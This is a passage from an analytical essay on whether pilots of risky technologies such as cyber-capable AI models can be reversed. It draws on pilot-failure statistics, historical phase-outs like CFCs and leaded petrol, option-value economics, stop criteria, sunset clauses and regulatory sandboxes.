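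Some pilots start with no prospect of spreading. The Usher Institute, a health research centre at the University of Edinburgh, described a review of digital health in which over 80% of the projects were small demonstrations with no plan for expansion. It would be a little unfair to call these projects failures.

### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

The widely repeated 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from a project at MIT. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. By their figures, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded with one. The 95% that had not succeeded includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among organisations that did run one, a quarter succeeded. For general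 tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four out of five of those that ran one.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the chart doesn't give its sample sizes. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about ten had piloted a specialised tool and about three had succeeded. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65%.

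The definition of success also varies. Beside the chart, success means that users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the summary, 5% is the share that "reached production", and also the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". In the Fortune story that helped to spread the figure, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is narrower still. Challapally and colleagues warn that their figures are only "directionally accurate" and that definitions of success may vary between organisations.

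A larger survey was misreported in a similar way. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 business and technology leaders, and 25% said their companies had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. The headline of The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misstates this share of companies as a share of pilots. Deloitte's result is consistent with the average company having moved anywhere from 10% to almost 55% of its experiments into production. The low figure assumes that the 25% moved exactly 40% of their experiments and the other companies moved none, while the high figure assumes that the 25% moved all of theirs and the others just under 40%.

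Other surveys measure different things. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied were in full production, twice the share of a year earlier. In *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% the year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Adoption is changing so fast that a failure rate from early 2025 is weak evidence about pilots that began in late 2026.

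Most pilots probably don't become norms, but the evidence can't support a single rate, and it covers very few sensitive pilots. Project Glasswing was unusual in having rich partners, an urgent purpose and the government's attention, so any of these rates would probably have underestimated its chances of becoming a norm.

### Five reversals

Reversals have the opposite selection problem, because the best-known attempts are the ones that succeeded. The five below involve very different technologies, and each is an exception to at least one popular rule about when reversal is possible.

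Manufacturers used **CFCs** to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays and make foam. World production was about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

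Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones, and created a fund that has given poorer countries billions of dollars towards the phase-out. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060, about half the value of the damage it would prevent to fisheries, farming and materials alone.

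Substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped most of its work on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it once a treaty looked likely. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

**Leaded petrol.** Adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking and let refiners make high-octane fuel cheaply. After workers who made the additive died of poisoning in 1924, the company selling it suspended sales and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. The committee spent a few months examining 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer experience might show harm and asked for further studies. Industry-funded researchers did most of those studies over the next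 40 years. Nearly all American petrol soon contained lead. Few cases better fit the claim that a successful pilot can entrench a risky technology, because a short, favourable study led to official endorsement and the harm took decades to establish.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers needed from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Petrol stations therefore had to offer unleaded fuel. Regulators then reduced the lead allowed in leaded petrol, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. They expected their steepest cut to cost refiners roughly $600 million in 1986, and let refiners trade lead allowances to keep the cost down. The average American's blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped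 in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

**Asbestos.** Builders valued asbestos because it is strong and cheap and does not burn. A British government report linked the dust to lung disease in 1930, and by the mid-1960s researchers had linked it to lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer with few other causes. World production did not peak until 1977, at about 4.8 million tonnes. Britain banned the two most dangerous kinds in 1985 and the last in 1999.

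In the United States, a court threw out most of a federal asbestos ban in 1991, yet asbestos use fell by more than 99% between 1973 and 2005. Lawsuits caused much of this decline. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims, and companies and their insurers had spent around $70 billion on them. Regulators banned the one kind of asbestos still in use in 2024, but gave some users up to 12 years to stop. Elsewhere, mines still produce over a million tonnes a year. In Britain, the fibres remain in many older buildings and about 5,000 people a year die from past exposure, so Bergen's second condition for reversibility, undoing the bad outcomes, is far from being met.

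**German nuclear power.** In 2000, when 19 reactors supplied about 30% of Germany's electricity, the government agreed with the power companies to close them gradually. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then changed its mind within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and shut eight at once. The last three closed in April 2023. The decision rested on nuclear waste and the risk of a rare, severe accident rather than on deaths in Germany, where no reactor had had an accident on the scale of Fukushima or Chernobyl.

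Germany eventually agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The greater harm may have been to people who breathed smoke from coal plants, which ran more as reactors closed. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. This estimate isn't conclusive, because it depends on the value placed on each death and on avoiding a rare nuclear disaster. But if it is roughly right, ending an entrenched technology did more harm than keeping it would have, at least for some years.

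Nuclear power is also a classic example of lock-in. *Unlocking Clean Energy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the US Navy picked three of more than ten possible reactor designs, quickly tested two and chose the light-water reactor for its ships. That design now accounts for around 90% of the world's nuclear capacity, partly because later American safety rules were written around it. Germany gave up nuclear power altogether, even though the industry had found it very hard to change reactor types.

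**Onion futures.** In 1955 onion futures made up about a fifth of trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Two traders bought nearly all the onions in Chicago, bet that the price would fall, and then flooded the market. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to 10 cents by March 1956, less than the price of the empty bag. Growers went bankrupt and complained to Congress, which banned the contracts in August 1958. The exchange sued, lost, and moved on to other products. Growers who had used the contracts to protect themselves against price changes had to make private deals instead.

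The manipulation was real, but futures trading in general probably had not harmed growers. The economists Holbrook Working and Roger Gray found in the early 1960s that onion prices had varied less over the season while futures were trading. The ban is still in force.

| Case | Use before the decision | Evidence of harm at the decision | Substitute at the decision | Who paid | Years from warning to decision, then to the end |
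|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, rich countries | Most refrigerators and many sprays | Good theory, cause of the hole unproven | In development | Producers and equipment owners | 13, then 9 |
| Leaded petrol, US | Nearly all petrol | Strong at high doses, disputed at low ones | Ready but dearer | Refiners and drivers | 49, then 23 |
| Asbestos, Britain | Over 100,000 tonnes imported a year | Overwhelming | Ready for most uses | Employers, insurers and building owners | 55, then 14 |
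| Nuclear power, Germany | About 30% of electricity | Accidents abroad | Partly ready | Power companies, taxpayers and people near coal plants | 14, then 23 |
| Onion futures, US | A fifth of one exchange's trading | One clear manipulation | Private contracts | Traders and some growers | 2, then about 1 |

The warning dates are debatable. For Germany, the table starts from Chernobyl in 1986, but starting from the protests of the 1970s would add a decade.

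### No simple rule survives

People who study these histories often propose conditions that make reversal possible. Five are common, and each has at least one exception:

- *Harm that people can trace to the technology.* Doctors could trace mesothelioma to asbestos more surely than almost any cancer to its cause, and Britain still took decades to ban it. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs before anyone had shown what caused the ozone hole.
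- *An available substitute.* CFCs had none ready for many uses. Ethanol could prevent engine knock in the 1920s, and refiners chose lead anyway.
- *Few producers.* This probably helped with CFCs. But by the 2000s one company, Innospec, made nearly all the lead additive for cars, and in 2010 it admitted bribing officials in Indonesia to keep the country buying.
- *Concentrated authority.* Congress ended onion futures with one law, but no single authority ended the use of CFCs worldwide, and American asbestos use collapsed without an effective ban.
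- *Compensation for the losers.* Onion traders and American refiners got none. German power companies got theirs a decade after the decision that cost them most.

These exceptions show only that no condition is strictly necessary or sufficient. Any of them could still make reversal more likely. Explanations based on industry self-interest are just as easy to construct. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and car makers needed unleaded petrol, so perhaps reversal happens when a powerful company stands to gain from it. This is plausible, but the pattern was found after the fact in two cases.

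To test whether a condition makes reversal more likely, we also need to study technologies that stayed in use. Suppose ten of 100 entrenched technologies are reversed, and eight of those ten had a substitute. If 72 of the 90 remaining technologies also had one, a substitute makes no difference, because 10% are reversed with or without it. If only 18 of the 90 had one, the chance of reversal is 31% with a substitute and 3% without. A researcher who studied only the ten reversals would find eight with substitutes in both cases, and so couldn't tell whether substitutes matter.

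These cases are also hard to apply to AI because copying an open-weight model doesn't leave the kind of trace that making CFCs does. CFCs are made in factories, and the gas escapes into the air. When emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities acted. The five cases are therefore more useful for thinking about products and practices than about a capability that anyone can copy.

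### What research on endings has found

Studies of phase-out mostly trace one industry through archives, statistics and interviews. Bruno Turnheim and Frank Geels followed British coal from 1913 to 1997 and found that economic and political pressures built up over decades before the industry and the government lost their commitment to it. Stirling (2018), in *How Deep Is Incumbency*, warns that such work can make an established technology look like a self-contained "regime" that the right policy could remove. He thinks the power behind it is usually spread more widely through institutions and culture, and that public protest and political struggle may matter more than policy design. His paper is theoretical. It is a reason to read the case studies cautiously, but it doesn't estimate how often reversal fails.

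Not every dominant technology blocks its successors. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology, which uses data up to 2015, covered six clean energy technologies. It classed nuclear power as locked in and biofuels, solar panels and batteries as at risk of lock-in, while wind turbines and efficient lighting had moved smoothly from one generation to the next. Silicon solar panels have since stayed dominant, as predicted, but they have also become far cheaper, so it is hard to see what harm their lock-in has done.

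Research on *policy termination*, the ending of government programmes and agencies, shows how selection can distort estimates of permanence. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman took 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, were still there 50 years later. This encouraged the belief that agencies are practically immortal. In 2002 David Lewis listed the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended. The two lists cover different periods and kinds of agency, but the results also differ because of how the lists were compiled. Kaufman's included only organisations that had already survived to 1923, and it missed any that began and ended between his two dates. Someone who judges how permanent technologies are by looking at those now in use makes the same mistake.

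The third line of research covers technologies that societies could have pursued but didn't. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects historical examples and argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned technologies leave little to notice. The method is to find a technology that looked feasible and valuable, then ask what stopped it. It can be hard to distinguish restraint from lack of interest. For example, the United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about $1 billion, but missiles had made it less useful and the shielding its reactor needed was dangerously heavy. Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it was. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret programme to make them.

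### The study that is missing

The five reversals chosen here show that an entrenched technology can be phased out, even one used in nearly every refrigerator. They aren't enough to determine how often attempts at reversal succeed, which condition matters most, or how long the next reversal will take. The five proposed conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and there are only five cases to compare.

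A proper study would begin with a list of pilots drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. Medicine already has registers of clinical trials, and Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 to follow how Chinese policies spread. For risky technologies, researchers could use procurement notices, regulators' permissions and companies' announcements, though companies may not announce every pilot. For each pilot, they would record its purpose, who might be harmed and what would count as success. Every few years they would check whether it had spread, whether anyone had tried to stop it and how much money and effort that had taken. They would classify pilots still undecided at the end of the study as unfinished rather than failed.

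Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of pilots become hard-to-reverse norms, measuring that share to within two percentage points would take about 460 pilots, of which only about 23 would become entrenched. If people tried to reverse a third of those, there would be about eight attempts to study, only three more than the five cases above, so testing the conditions for reversal would take thousands of pilots. The study would also have to run for a long time, because one that followed leaded petrol for 40 years from 1923 would have recorded a success.

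## How can a pilot be run so that it can still be stopped?

No study has yet shown which pilots become hard to reverse, but people starting a pilot today can still influence how hard it will be to stop. Economists have a way to value the ability to stop, which they first developed for decisions such as whether to build on a wild area.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden downside if people could learn more by waiting. Economists call the value of waiting to learn *quasi-option value*, or loosely *option value*. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn.

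Suppose an organisation is considering a new technology over two periods. Adopting it brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second, it brings either another gain of 10, with probability 0.8, or a loss of 60, with probability 0.2. The organisation can instead start with a trial that is too small to bring any gain or loss but reveals by the end of the first period whether the loss would occur.

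| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | 6 |
| Run the small trial, then decide | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Adopt now, and stop free of charge if the loss is coming | 10 + 0.8 × 10 | 18 |

A manager who overlooked the chance to learn would choose irreversible adoption, which is worth 6. Waiting and then adopting blindly would be worth −4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60), so the manager would not adopt after waiting and would value waiting at 0. The trial raises that value to 8, and the increase is the quasi-option value. Irreversible adoption can still be the better choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original argument that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which may still exceed the costs. If the first period's gain were 15, irreversible adoption would be worth 11 and would beat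 waiting.

Stopping usually involves some loss. If that loss is *c*, adopting now is worth 18 − 0.2*c*, because there is a one in five chance of incurring it. Adopting now is better than waiting only if *c* is below 50. If *c* is between 50 and 60, an organisation that has adopted should still stop when it learns of the harm, but it would have done better to wait. Above 60, the loss from stopping is greater than the harm, so the adoption is irreversible in practice even if reversing it is physically possible.

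The example assumes that everyone is neutral about risk and values a gain next period as much as one today. Its most important assumption is that the small trial reveals the harm. Suppose the trial detects a coming loss only with probability *s*, and otherwise looks clean. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12(1 − *s*), which beats irreversible adoption only if *s* is above five-sixths. For a rare harm, the rule of three suggests that eight weeks at 50 organisations would give a detection probability far below five-sixths.

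Poor detection also makes an exit less valuable. Being able to stop for free adds 12 to the value of adoption if the harm always shows in time, but only 6 if it does so in half of cases. An organisation that pays for an exit but doesn't look for harm wastes much of what it spends on the exit.

The example also counts everybody's losses. Suppose outsiders would bear 40 of the 60. Adopting irreversibly at once would then be worth 14 to the organisation (10 + 8 − 4), so it would adopt without waiting. After learning of the harm, it would refuse to stop if stopping cost it more than 20, although society would gain from stopping at any cost below 60. In a sensitive pilot, somebody other than the operator therefore needs the power to stop it.

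### Does the harm show with time, or only with use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of turning out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Any sector already using the technology then has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

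Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology could not go back. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × *L*

where *L* is everything the sector would lose by being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore go first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as μ falls.

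With these numbers, and with the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year and nearly 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because, in the model, a faster-improving technology also does more damage, and most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay loses little of their value. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement raises the best rate of adoption.

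Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions, and the 40 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. They chose the 20% by doubling the median answer from a survey of AI experts about existential risk. If disasters took two years to arrive instead of 20, society would learn ten times as fast. The more general result, that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, doesn't depend on those numbers. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because the uses that are most dangerous to society can be among the most profitable.

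The model assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows only when people use the technology. Suppose an AI tool yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 70 in each. A regulator who could learn nothing should allow the tool only if the chance that it is harmful is below 14% (10/70). If full adoption reveals the truth after one period and can then be reversed without loss, the regulator should allow the tool if that chance is below 25%. Gans finds that learning from use can justify limited adoption even when adoption is irreversible.

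Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anybody felling the trees. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental harm was usually more like the second case. A cyber-capable model raises questions of both kinds. A laboratory can test whether the model's patches break a bank's software before any bank depends on the model. But people can learn how criminals will respond to every hospital using the same model only after many hospitals have adopted it.

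*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning and proposes a cap on how far a company can expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, so companies can believe the regulator will keep to it.

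A cap for Project Glasswing might have allowed an expansion to 200 organisations only once the record ruled out more than 20 serious incidents a year among them, or one per organisation every ten years. The original 50 would have needed about seven months without an incident to rule out that rate. Anthropic expanded after eight weeks, but waiting seven months would have taken it to about the time it expected rivals to have comparable models. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory assumes a single company that the regulator can fully control, and no attackers who ignore the cap. It also assumes that expansion cannot be undone, so the case for a strict cap is weaker where stopping is easy.

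### Stop criteria

A cap limits the damage while people are learning. A *stop criterion* is a result, chosen before the pilot begins, that will pause or end it. Without one, a sponsor can explain away each bad result, as some officials did in the English health pilots.

Medicine has long experience of running trials that can be stopped. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, tested a combination of hormones in a trial of more than 16,000 women. The researchers decided beforehand how strong the evidence of extra breast cancers would have to be to stop the trial, and an independent board monitored the results as they came in. In 2002 the evidence was that strong, and they ended the trial about three years early. Millions of women were already taking hormones, but within a year prescriptions for the combination fell by about two-thirds. Later research suggested that younger women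 faced smaller risks than the headlines implied, so some may have given up a useful treatment.

A stop criterion for an AI model could work in much the same way. If one serious incident per 100 organisation-years is tolerable, 200 organisations using the model for a year should expect two incidents on average. A rule that pauses the pilot at the sixth incident would stop an acceptable model less than 2% of the time, and one five times as dangerous 93% of the time. No such rule works well in a pilot of 50 organisations over eight weeks, because even stopping at the first incident would miss the more dangerous model about two times in three.

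A pilot needs a rule for pausing that is based on the kind of incident as well as the number. Counting incidents works when they are unrelated. But if all 200 organisations use the same model, one incident that reveals a defect in the model itself should be enough for a pause, because the other 199 are exposed to the same defect.

Governments seldom commit themselves this firmly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, looked at four prominent AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. All four could change, but none specified what information would prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. That is a good defence of a vague law about AI in general, but a much weaker one of a vague plan for a single pilot with a known purpose, known users and a fixed length.

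### Permission that expires

Unlike a stop criterion, which somebody has to act on, an expiry date ends the practice unless somebody acts to continue it. Legislators call this a *sunset clause*.

Texas applies the idea to its state agencies, usually every 12 years. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the steps. The agency evaluates itself, and then a separate commission's staff analyse its performance and costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright since the late 1970s, a small minority of those it has reviewed.

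Research on sunset clauses is less encouraging than their popularity suggests. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the literature and the experience of nine countries and the EU, and found that the clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. An expiry date is meant to make a rule's supporters prove its worth, but it mainly gives them notice to organise. They know the subject and share an interest in the rule, while the people who would gain from ending it are scattered. The evaluations also tended to focus on whether a rule had met its own goals and to neglect the burden it placed on other people.

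Renewal can become routine. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* argues that American state agencies learned to survive their reviews, so most of the gains probably came in the first round. Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because of a dispute.

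*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41% in its 19th. Most of the temporary laws he studied expired, but some may have done so only because they dealt with a temporary need. Those cases would be little evidence of whether an expiry date can end a practice that people have come to rely on. Bar-Siman-Tov also found that the use of temporary laws did not fit the theory that legislators pass them as experiments.

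For a pilot, the failures matter more than the average. By the renewal date, the users and the supplier will be organised, but outsiders who might be harmed probably won't be. Requiring an evaluation helps a little. North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state that has put time limits on nearly all its laws since 2005, makes the responsible ministry submit one to justify an extension, according to FÖV Speyer's *Development of guidance for the evaluation of legal norms*. But a ministry that wants to keep its law is a poor judge of it. Having separate staff do the evaluation, as Texas does, is better, provided they must also count harm to people outside the pilot.

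Expiry dates can be just as useful for restrictions. *Bürokratieabbau durch Sunset-Legislation* (Freytag and Schuhmann, 2022), a German paper in favour of sunset clauses, cites reports that approving a wind turbine can take up to eight years, by which time the manufacturer may have stopped making that turbine. Rules for vetting the users of today's AI models could become obsolete much faster, particularly once open-weight models have the same abilities.

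### What have regulatory sandboxes achieved?

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets firms test a new product on a limited number of customers under its supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Guerreiro and colleagues make a theoretical case for a similar scheme. AI developers may be more optimistic about risk than the regulator, which can't observe what they believe. In that case, a tax on expected harm fails because the regulator doesn't know what tax would change a developer's mind. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a model can go straight to the public or needs a trial on a few users. After a trial, the regulator either allows wider release or withdraws the model.

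The scheme depends on how much a small trial reveals. In the paper's model, a trial with *m* users produces useful information with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to make this certain and α is less than one. If κ is 10,000 and α is one-half, 100 users give a 10% chance of learning something useful and 2,500 give a 50% chance. If α is close to zero, even a few users are almost certain to produce useful information. Nobody knows α for a cyber-capable AI model, and it probably differs by kind of harm.

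Evidence from real sandboxes mostly measures how well firms did. The Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that had completed tests in its first group were going on to a wider launch. The regulator may have chosen good products or fixed bad ones, or the tests may have been too easy. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox than similar firms outside it. Investors may have had better information about these firms, or may have treated admission to the sandbox as a seal of approval, the same signalling effect that helped credit derivatives. Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

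Guerreiro and colleagues call Project Glasswing an example of the limited release that their theory predicts, and it fits their first stage well. In the second stage, though, Anthropic itself decided that its safeguards were good enough for a public release. Guerreiro and colleagues designed their scheme because developers who make this choice themselves give too little weight to harm to others.

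### Practising the exit

A written exit plan is only a guess about *c* until somebody tries it. For years, Netflix has switched off some of its own servers during normal operation to make sure its service survives. A bank could do the same with an AI model by turning it off for a week every three months and recording what stops working, who has to step in and what that costs. If the first drill causes little disruption and the fourth causes chaos, the bank has measured entrenchment while it can still act.

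Besides lost access, such a drill should cover the case where a bank stops using a model because it suspects the model's work. The bank then needs to know what the model has already changed, since a bad patch stays in place after the model is gone. A complete log of the model's changes would let engineers find and check them. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that a firm recovering from an attack has to be able to trust its systems and records as well as get them running.

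**A second supplier** makes an exit more realistic, but the benefit depends on what the two suppliers share. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud service they both use, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The Dubai regulator warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can conceal this kind of dependence. A bank acting alone may not be able to find it, because it can't see its suppliers' contracts.

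**Shared incident reports** let organisations judge the risk from more than their own pilots. An organisation learns very little about the risk from its own eight weeks without an incident. If 50 organisations pool their records, they have 50 times as much experience to judge from, provided that incidents are independent. Firms considering the technology can also use the pooled records, so they don't have to infer its safety from other firms' adoption.

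However, companies have reasons not to report incidents. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible danger may later help somebody suing the company. Where reporting is voluntary, companies may therefore report few incidents either because the technology is safe or because their lawyers are cautious. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties in return.

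Regulators can also say plainly that a trial is not an endorsement. The Dubai paper says that its suggestions "do not create, change, or signal supervisory requirements". Such a statement takes little effort and gives a bank something to cite if it decides not to adopt the technology. There is no good evidence that these statements work, and they can't offset capital relief or legal protection.

### What applied to cyber-capable models in December 2026?

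On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September.

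Outside auditors are an improvement on companies judging themselves. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor who depends on a company for business has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when the firms that created mortgage securities paid for their ratings. Another limitation is that the deadlines apply to developers, so even a perfect audit of Anthropic would not show how a hospital would manage without Claude.

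| Design | Nearest equivalent for cyber-capable models |
|---|---|
| Stop criteria | A common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks, which Anthropic promised in June to develop with other companies |
| Independent evaluation | Government tests before release, and the Accord's outside auditors |
| Cap on expansion | Vetting, which controls who gets access but not how fast the total grows |
| Exit plans | EU rules for financial firms, covering services that support critical functions |
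| Second supplier | At least two competing suppliers, though no general duty to use both |
| Incident reports | Banks' existing duties to report serious IT incidents |

The developers' access terms mostly protect the public from bad users, whom the companies can quickly cut off. The terms do nothing for an honest customer that loses access, as Glasswing's partners did in June. Glasswing's best-known milestones, the 90-day report and the safeguards for a general release, covered what would happen if the trial went well, and neither defined a result that would end the trial.

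American regulators have come closer to the right question by asking banks whether they can control the AI agents in their cyber defences, which a bank could answer with the results of an exit drill. In Europe, much depends on whether a bank classifies a flaw-finding model as supporting a critical function. A model that scans old code twice a year probably doesn't support one, but a model that has to approve every software release probably does. A bank can move from the first to the second through small decisions that nobody reviews as a whole.

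### When waiting is the greater danger

Defenders can object that all this assumes they have time to wait. If, in the first example, going without the technology in the first period led to a loss of 5 because attackers exploited flaws that nobody had looked for, waiting would be worth 3, less than the 6 from irreversible adoption. Any loss above 2 would make waiting the worse choice. With attacks rising as they did in the autumn of 2026, many organisations could reasonably think their losses from waiting would be that large.

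This is a strong argument against long trials and tight caps, but not against exits. A free exit still adds 12 to the value of adopting immediately. The objection also barely applies to drills, change logs, stop criteria and incident reports, because they don't make anybody wait.

A cap can also stay in place if it limits what the model may do instead of how many organisations may use it. A mistake by a model that only reports flaws wastes an engineer's afternoon, while one by a model that changes live systems without asking can shut down a payment network. Hundreds of hospitals and water companies could start using models to report flaws immediately, then let them change live systems as evidence builds up. This follows Acemoglu and Lensman's rule that adoption should start with the uses where the least can be lost, and it still gives advocates of faster access most of what they want.

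A second supplier gives attackers another way in. If each supplier has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that exposes the bank's unpatched flaws, using two nearly doubles the chance of exposure. For a small organisation with one security engineer, the added risk could easily outweigh the benefit. A bank can get most of the benefit more safely by keeping the second supplier on standby. The bank signs the contract, completes the vetting and tests the model on harmless sample code, but sends nothing sensitive until it needs to switch.

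Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent people from ever getting it. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to document their tests. Ignorance about a risk may justify postponing a ban, but not a duty to report incidents, since regulators would learn about the risk from those reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025, only the EU had enacted incident reporting for the most advanced AI systems, and none had fully required developers to document how they would shut a system down.

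Their argument also applies to stop criteria, because a rule that ends a pilot only after somebody proves serious harm sets the same trap. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, since proof that CFCs were destroying ozone helped to strengthen the Montreal Protocol. But the amount of proof required should depend on how much the decision would sacrifice. Suppose a short pause would sacrifice 1 unit of benefit and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of 60. Pausing then makes sense whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds one in 60. If ending the practice for good would sacrifice 30 units, the chance has to exceed one in two. A pilot can therefore require much less proof for a pause than for a permanent end.

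Caution also does harm, some of it to people who never hear about the decision. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability. Casper and colleagues think process rules impose so little burden that this hardly matters, and they are probably right about OpenAI or Anthropic. The burden is heavier for a water company whose only engineer already has more flaws than she can patch. For users like that, the supplier or a government agency would have to run the drills and collect the incident reports, or nobody would do it.
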